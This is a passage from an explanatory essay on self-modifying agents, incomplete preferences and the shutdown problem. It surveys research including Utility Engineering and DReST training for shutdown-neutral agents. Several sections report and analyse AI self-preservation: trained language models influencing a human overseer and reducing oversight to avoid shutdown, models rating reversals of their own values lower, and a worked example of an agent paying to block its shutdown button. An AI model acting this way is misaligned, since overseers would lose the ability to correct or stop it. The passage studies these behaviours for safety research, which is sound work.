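The first agent makes the edit. The second sees no difference between making it and not making it, so it might do so by accident. Only the third has a reason to leave its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function. They warn that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build one of the first two kinds of agent.

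Hibbard had already shown that such an agent has at least one best policy that leaves it unmodified. Everitt and colleagues prove that all of its best policies essentially leave it unmodified, which is a better guarantee for safety because it holds whichever one the agent follows. The agent can still make useful edits, such as rewriting its code to run faster while behaving in almost the same way.

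This supports Omohundro's claim that a maximiser will protect its goals, but not his claim that other agents will become maximisers, because every agent in the model starts with a utility function. Foresight and a commitment to present standards are also not enough to keep other agents stable. The agent that aims for 12 foresees exactly what each successor will do and judges the results by its present standard, but still prefers a successor unlike itself. The maximiser is stable because the choices that are best by its standard in each scenario are also best on average, which needn't be true when the standard is distance from a target.

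### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues study agents that always find the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but considers agents with four kinds of defect. The agent may choose actions that are slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate.

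An agent with the first defect can do itself serious harm. Let ε be the most value it can lose by a suboptimal choice, as judged when it chooses, and let γ be the weight it gives to each step relative to the one before. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as high as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most value the agent could ever get. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives these limits:

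| Step | Largest possible loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 1.75 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. Suppose it considers, at the start, turning itself into an agent that works perfectly for 66 steps and then never achieves anything again. Judged from the first step, this would lose only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within its margin of error, so it might make the edit. An agent that couldn't modify itself would reconsider at step 67, when giving up would lose 10, a thousand times its margin of error. The loss grows faster with heavier discounting. With γ = 0.5, the possible loss doubles at each step and reaches the maximum of 2 at the ninth.

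The other three defects don't make losses grow exponentially. An agent whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step can lose at most 0.2 in this example, however long it runs. It optimises perfectly for a goal that is nearly right, so it never makes an edit that looks harmful by that goal. Tětek and colleagues find that this holds for any combination of the three, but that adding even a small optimisation error can make the losses grow exponentially.

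An agent that almost maximises expected utility may therefore be much less stable than an exact maximiser. It resembles a satisficer whose threshold is always just below the best available result, and some of the policies above that threshold end in disaster. If the booking agent installed a utility function but kept making small mistakes in applying it, the function wouldn't protect the agent from later edits. The agent should include this risk in r, the loss from making a change, unless it can also give up the ability to edit itself again.

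These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly. In their model, the agent can make any edit at any time, and the largest mistake within the margin is no less likely than a tiny one. The model also includes no way for people to correct the agent's goals or behaviour while it runs, and Tětek and colleagues see their result as another reason to research how to do that.

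## A model shaped by training instead of by its own choice

The agents described so far inspect their own preferences and decide whether to change them. Most AI models get their preferences from training instead. Developers give a model a task, score what it does, and adjust the numbers inside it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model doesn't weigh each adjustment against its current preferences, so the inequality n × f > r + s no longer determines whether those preferences change.

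Suppose the company trains a booking model in simulated negotiations and rewards it for the money it has left at the end. A model that pays $1 a trade to go from Cardiff to Amsterdam to Bangkok and back to Cardiff scores badly, so training makes those trades rarer, but only if the simulations include a broker who offers all three cities. Omohundro contrasted evolution, which removes only the weaknesses that animals suffer from, with an agent that looks for its weaknesses in advance. Training resembles evolution in this respect, unless a designer foresees the missing situations and adds them.

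Training can also reward inconsistency. Suppose the company instead scores each answer by asking its board to vote, and the board, like the one Bales describes, prefers plan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A model that learns to predict the votes gets the highest score and acquires circular preferences. Training removes circular preferences only when the score depends on the outcome of the whole series of choices.

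Training can create a separate pressure towards completeness that doesn't involve losses from trading. Thornley points out that developers often train agents in Markov decision processes, where the agent always knows what state it is in and every action earns a numerical reward. There, at least one of the best policies picks a single action in each state. An agent trained to follow that policy always makes the same choice from the same options, so by the reliable-choice definition it has no preferential gaps among them. If the conference earns slightly more reward than the staff training course, training pushes the model towards always choosing the conference. If the two earn exactly the same, the reward doesn't favour either.

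### Situations that training never presents

Rewards don't directly affect choices that never come up in training. The model's behaviour in those cases depends on how it generalises, and researchers disagree about how far training determines this.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, considers a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep revisiting. Neither state appeared in training. If a reward function fits the agent's training and makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of the two states gives another function that fits the training just as well but doesn't make shutdown the best choice. If the agent is equally likely to have learned either function, the chance that it shuts down is at most one half. With nine states that it could keep revisiting,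 the same argument lowers the limit to one tenth.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects the assumption that the two functions are equally likely. In Thorstad's example, someone finds an unattended albino snake. They have never faced this choice, but they have learned not to steal, so they walk away. They could do many other things, such as use the snake to scare children, but that doesn't make walking away much less likely. Thorstad argues that current models similarly learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. He accepts that they do this imperfectly, and that training with more shutdown requests might make them safer.

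If Thorstad is right, a trained model can have a preference that nothing ever rewarded. Suppose the booking model has learned to choose halls with more seats. It may then reliably pick the larger Corn Exchange over the Pier Pavilion, although developers demolished both before its training began. Armstrong's agent doesn't form this preference because it has no reason to. The trained model doesn't need a reason, since the preference results from what it has learned about other halls. A model could also lack the preference without ever having considered whether it was worth forming.

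### What language models say they prefer

A language model is trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether the stated choices of such models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", and used them to test 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't count as a preference.

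They then fitted a model developed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), because a model's answers can vary. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average, the formula gives 50 per cent. If their averages are far apart compared with the spreads, it gives nearly 0 or 100 per cent.

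Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the researchers treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. Larger models also made circular choices less often. The researchers took random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices between them would be circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. If a model tossed a coin for each of the three pairs, the rate would be 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

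Some of the fall in circles may only reflect the growing decisiveness, because a model that was indifferent between everything would score about 25 per cent on this test without having any circular preferences. A low rate can also leave many circles for a broker to find. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a rate of half a per cent would mean about 100,000 circles.

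The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also used simple linear formulas to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and these predictions were better for larger models too. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

In tests of expected utility with lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, the utility fitted to a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities in larger models. The same was true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in 2028 with victories by particular candidates. But a small average error doesn't rule out violations of independence. The fund manager with the Allais preferences reversed its choice because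 of a difference of about 0.001 between two scores.

One of their other results suggests a kind of inconsistency that grows with scale. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls quickly over the first few months and more slowly after that. Larger models fitted this curve better than smaller ones, and fitted the exponential curve less well. Suppose a model divides the value of money by 1 + 0.2n if it arrives in n months. It compares $1,000 with $1,100 a month later:

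| When the smaller sum arrives | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,100 a month later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | $917 | $1,000 |
| In 12 months | $294 | $306 | $1,100 |

If the model still used this curve a year later, it would want to switch from the $1,100 it had chosen to the $1,000. A broker could charge it for both choices. An exponential curve avoids this because each month's delay reduces the value by the same proportion. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about delays from the present, so they didn't observe such a reversal.

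The test also covered outcomes that a language model could never bring about or experience, such as becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. The models still answered, and the larger ones mostly did so decisively. They learned these preferences from human writing, which contains plenty of views about kayaks and fast-food jobs, rather than forming them for a reason. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Armstrong's claim that an agent has no reason to form a preference between impossible outcomes.

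Mazeika and colleagues suggest that shared training data also explains why larger models have more similar utilities. The unlosing agent's final ranking depended on which offers it happened to get, so we would expect such agents to develop different rankings if they received different offers. The utilities of language models instead become more alike as the models get larger, which is easier to explain if they learn a ranking from their data than if each one resolves its own circular preferences as they arise.

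### Whether the question creates the preference

The instruction to answer only "A" or "B" prevents a model from answering that it can't compare the two outcomes, but not every recorded preference is an artefact of this instruction. A model without a preference could answer at random or always name the first option, and its score averaged over both orders would be near 50 per cent. A model that picks the same outcome every time in both orders has a preference by the reliable-choice definition, at least when asked in this way.

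The difficulty is with the undecided answers. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that answering "A" is its way of expressing indifference. They add that for many models, averaging over the two orders makes the fitted utilities much more accurate.

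But the model would have given the same answers if it had a preferential gap between the car and any sum from, say, $2,000 to $6,000. To tell a gap from indifference, we have to improve one option slightly, and changing the sum by thousands of dollars is too crude for that. If GPT-4o reliably chose $3,100 over $3,000 but was equally undecided between the car and either sum, this would be evidence of a gap.

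A good statistical fit doesn't settle whether the model has a gap in its preferences either. Suppose we give $3,000 an average utility of 0 and $3,100 an average of 0.5, each with a spread of 0.1, and give the car an average of 0.25 and a spread of 5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose $3,100 over $3,000 more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but will choose either sum over the car only about half the time. An agent with a gap behaves this way, yet the method fits its choices while giving every outcome a number. The method would fit poorly only if the model also had sharp preferences between cars, because with spreads of 5, it predicts that a car with an average utility 0.5 higher would be chosen only about 53 per cent of the time.

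Decisiveness is an imperfect measure of completeness. An agent that always chose the same outcome from each pair would have complete preferences, but so would one that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes, even though it would be as indecisive as possible. Mazeika and colleagues call decisiveness "one proxy" for completeness, and say that it doesn't by itself distinguish coherent preferences from random ones.

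The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options or put the questions after long records of software work. These checks rule out many accidents of phrasing, but the model still had to choose in all of them. A test for gaps in the model's preferences would have to let it decline to choose, or offer it slightly better versions of both outcomes.

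Another experiment let models answer questions freely, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but a utility function that fits nearly all of a model's forced choices may still fail to predict many of its other answers. The models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The trend with scale suggests that newer models would be more decisive, but only new tests could confirm it.

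### Changing a model's preferences from outside

Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences. They had a larger model play American citizens with realistic census profiles and collected six citizens' votes on each of 12,746 questions. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the votes on about four fifths of the questions. On the remaining questions, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

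The training therefore affected choices it hadn't included, as Thorstad would expect. This is a fairly easy case, because the questions all came from a pool of 373 outcomes. The researchers trained the model on about 15 per cent of the 69,378 possible pairs and tested it on others. A model that learned roughly how much citizens liked each outcome could work out most of the remaining answers. The effect on choices between outcomes outside the pool would be harder to predict.

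The model did not choose how training shaped it. The researchers asked models to rate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed, and larger models tended to give lower ratings when the preference was strong. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but the answers are only statements and, as the researchers say, don't indicate that current models resist changes to their values. The test also covers only the reversal of existing preferences. A model that would object to reversing its preference for Cardiff over Bangkok might not object to acquiring a preference where it had none.

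### Rewarding an agent for varying its choices

If ordinary rewards push a model towards reliable choices, a different reward might produce a lasting gap in its preferences. Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown relies on this possibility. He calls a possible life of the agent, which ends when somebody shuts it down, a "trajectory". His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), is that the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. When such an agent can choose how long it lives, it should choose at random.

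In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to behave this way in small grids. In their main example, the agent can collect coins worth 1, 2 or 3 and has four moves before shutdown. Stepping on a certain square presses a button that gives it four more moves. The agent can reach the coin worth 2 without the extra moves and the coin worth 3 with them.

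The agent plays the same grid many times in a row without being able to remember or observe how long its earlier lives were. For collecting a coin of value c in round i, it gets

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a life of that length. The researchers set λ at 0.9, so the reward falls each time the agent repeats a length. In the third round, after two long lives, the agent gets 0.9 for collecting the best coin in another long life and about 1.11 for collecting the best coin in a short one.

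Dividing by m removes the advantage of long lives. The agent has no memory, so it can't alternate between lengths and must either favour one every time or choose at random. Over 64 rounds, an agent that always chooses a long life and always gets the best coin earns a total reward of about 19, while an agent that chooses either length with equal probability, and gets the best coin in each, averages about 67. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policies choose each available length equally often and collect as much as possible given the length. They call the reward DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories".

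The experiment scored agents on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is how random its choice of length is. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Agents trained with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. Both learned to collect nearly all the coins available to them, and took about the same time to learn this.

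In a more complicated task, developers may not know m, so the researchers left it out of another experiment. One coin was worth 1 and the other was worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This result is weaker than it may sound, because an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 chooses one of the two lengths about 89 per cent of the time, although it still lacks a preference by the reliable-choice definition.

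### New grids and a language model

These agents learned a separate policy for each grid and couldn't generalise to others. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks, which can generalise. They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others that the agents hadn't seen, even in rotated or reflected form.

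| Training | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The zeros support the idea that ordinary rewards produce reliable choices. Those reliable choices carried over to grids the agents had never seen, as did most of the DReST agents' randomness. The DReST agents were less useful than the others on the training grids but more useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

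They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of a similar choice. Each described two coins and a button and listed five options. On 1,000 new descriptions, a model trained with the ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the more valuable coin. The DReST model did this 436 times. The other 564 times, it left the button alone and took the less valuable coin, so it never chose any of the three wasteful options. The new descriptions differed from the old ones mainly in the values of the coins, so this is limited evidence about how the difference between the two models would generalise.

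Two models can be equally useful by this measure even if one collects more coins overall. If the coins are worth 2 and 4, the model trained with the ordinary reward gets 4 every time, while one that picks each length half the time averages 3, and both have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad objects that this hides a serious loss of performance. If a longer life let the agent collect 100 coins instead of 2, a perfectly neutral agent would still choose the short life half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because an agent that always picked the longer life would have the preference they want to avoid.

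### Maximising while ignoring the odds of shutdown

Thornley's answer to worries of this kind is that every option open to a deployed agent normally gives some chance to each length. He proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies a rule for such choices that he calls Neutrality+. If lotteries X and Y give a positive chance to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X whenever

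u(X | l₁) + u(X | l₂) + … > u(Y | l₁) + u(Y | l₂) + …,

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the agent's life has length l. The probabilities of the lengths themselves don't appear.

Suppose the booking agent earns commission and the company may shut it down either tonight or next week. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone or pay £5 to try to block it tonight, which usually works.

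| Option | Chance of shutdown tonight | Earnings if tonight | Earnings if next week | Expected earnings | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 50% | £10 | £100 | £55 | £110 |
| Block it | 10% | £5 | £95 | £86 | £100 |

An agent that maximised expected earnings would block the button, but one that follows Neutrality+ leaves it alone, because blocking it loses £5 however long the agent's life turns out to be. Leaving the button alone means giving up £31 in expected earnings, which is the kind of loss that Thorstad has in mind, but the agent has to accept that loss to avoid interfering with the button.

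This agent maximises within each length, but it is not an expected utility maximiser because it violates independence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there is any work tonight. If there isn't, the agent earns nothing and has a 50 per cent chance of being shut down tonight. Before the toss, the agent compares two plans for what to do if there is work. Leaving the button alone averages £5 if shutdown comes tonight and £50 if it comes next week, a total of £55. Blocking the button averages £0.83 and £61.07, a total of £61.90. The agent now prefers the plan to block, although the toss only added an even chance of the same third lottery to both options.

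The agent blocks the button if it makes a plan before the toss and keeps to it, but leaves the button alone if it chooses afresh afterwards. The plan includes blocking because blocking makes the longer life more common when there is work than when there isn't. The agent ignores how likely a long life is, but it still cares what its long lives contain. The manoeuvre resembles the one in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Keeping to a plan in this way, known as resolute choice, protects an agent's preference gaps from money pumps, but here it would lead the agent to interfere with its own shutdown.

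### Tests of interference with shutdown

Whether training for POST produces anything like Neutrality+ is an empirical question. Thornley and colleagues argued that it should, because an agent willing to choose between two options by tossing a coin would be foolish to pay somebody to bias the coin. They expected that advanced agents would not also choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

Cullen and colleagues gave their language models 100 prompts, each offering two options. One option had a higher expected reward but involved influencing a human overseer and reducing oversight. The other kept the oversight and had a higher reward for a given length of the model's life. The model trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model did so 47 per cent of the time. This is a large improvement, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would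 never have influenced the overseer. A figure so close to half suggests that the model may have learned to choose at random whenever a prompt resembled its training, without learning to avoid giving up reward for a longer life.

A later post on the project, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes experiments with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test again differed from the training. The models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened, and the post reports two measures of how often they did.

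| Measure | Qwen, without DReST | Qwen, with DReST | Llama, without DReST | Llama, with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

After the training, the models almost never favoured influencing shutdown, so they were doing more than tossing a fair coin. But they still had about a 23 per cent chance of giving something up to influence it. If an agent made this choice every day, and each choice was independent, it would have a 93 per cent chance of interfering at least once in ten days, which would be a serious weakness.

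### Whether trained systems complete their own preferences

None of these experiments shows a trained system filling gaps in its own preferences, and none was designed to. The agents in the grids could move and collect coins but couldn't change their own networks. The language models answered separate prompts and couldn't retrain themselves or choose a successor. When a model's choices became more reliable, it was because developers had changed its size, data or reward.

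The experiments provide a starting point for such a test. Researchers could take a DReST model with a known gap, let it choose the reward for its next round of training, and see whether it picked one that would remove the gap. If it had no preference between the rewards, its choice would probably depend on an incidental detail, such as the order of the options. Researchers could then charge a small fee for the reward that removes the gap. A model that paid would be a clear case of what Omohundro predicted, while one that declined would fit Thornley's view that money pumps give an agent no reason to complete its preferences if it can keep to a plan.

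Cullen and colleagues plan first to test whether agents trained for POST follow Neutrality+ when chance affects the length of their lives. They then plan to move to larger environments in which language models use computers and browse the web. Agents in those environments will face long series of related choices, so researchers can test whether a gap lasts when an agent could gain something by planning around it.
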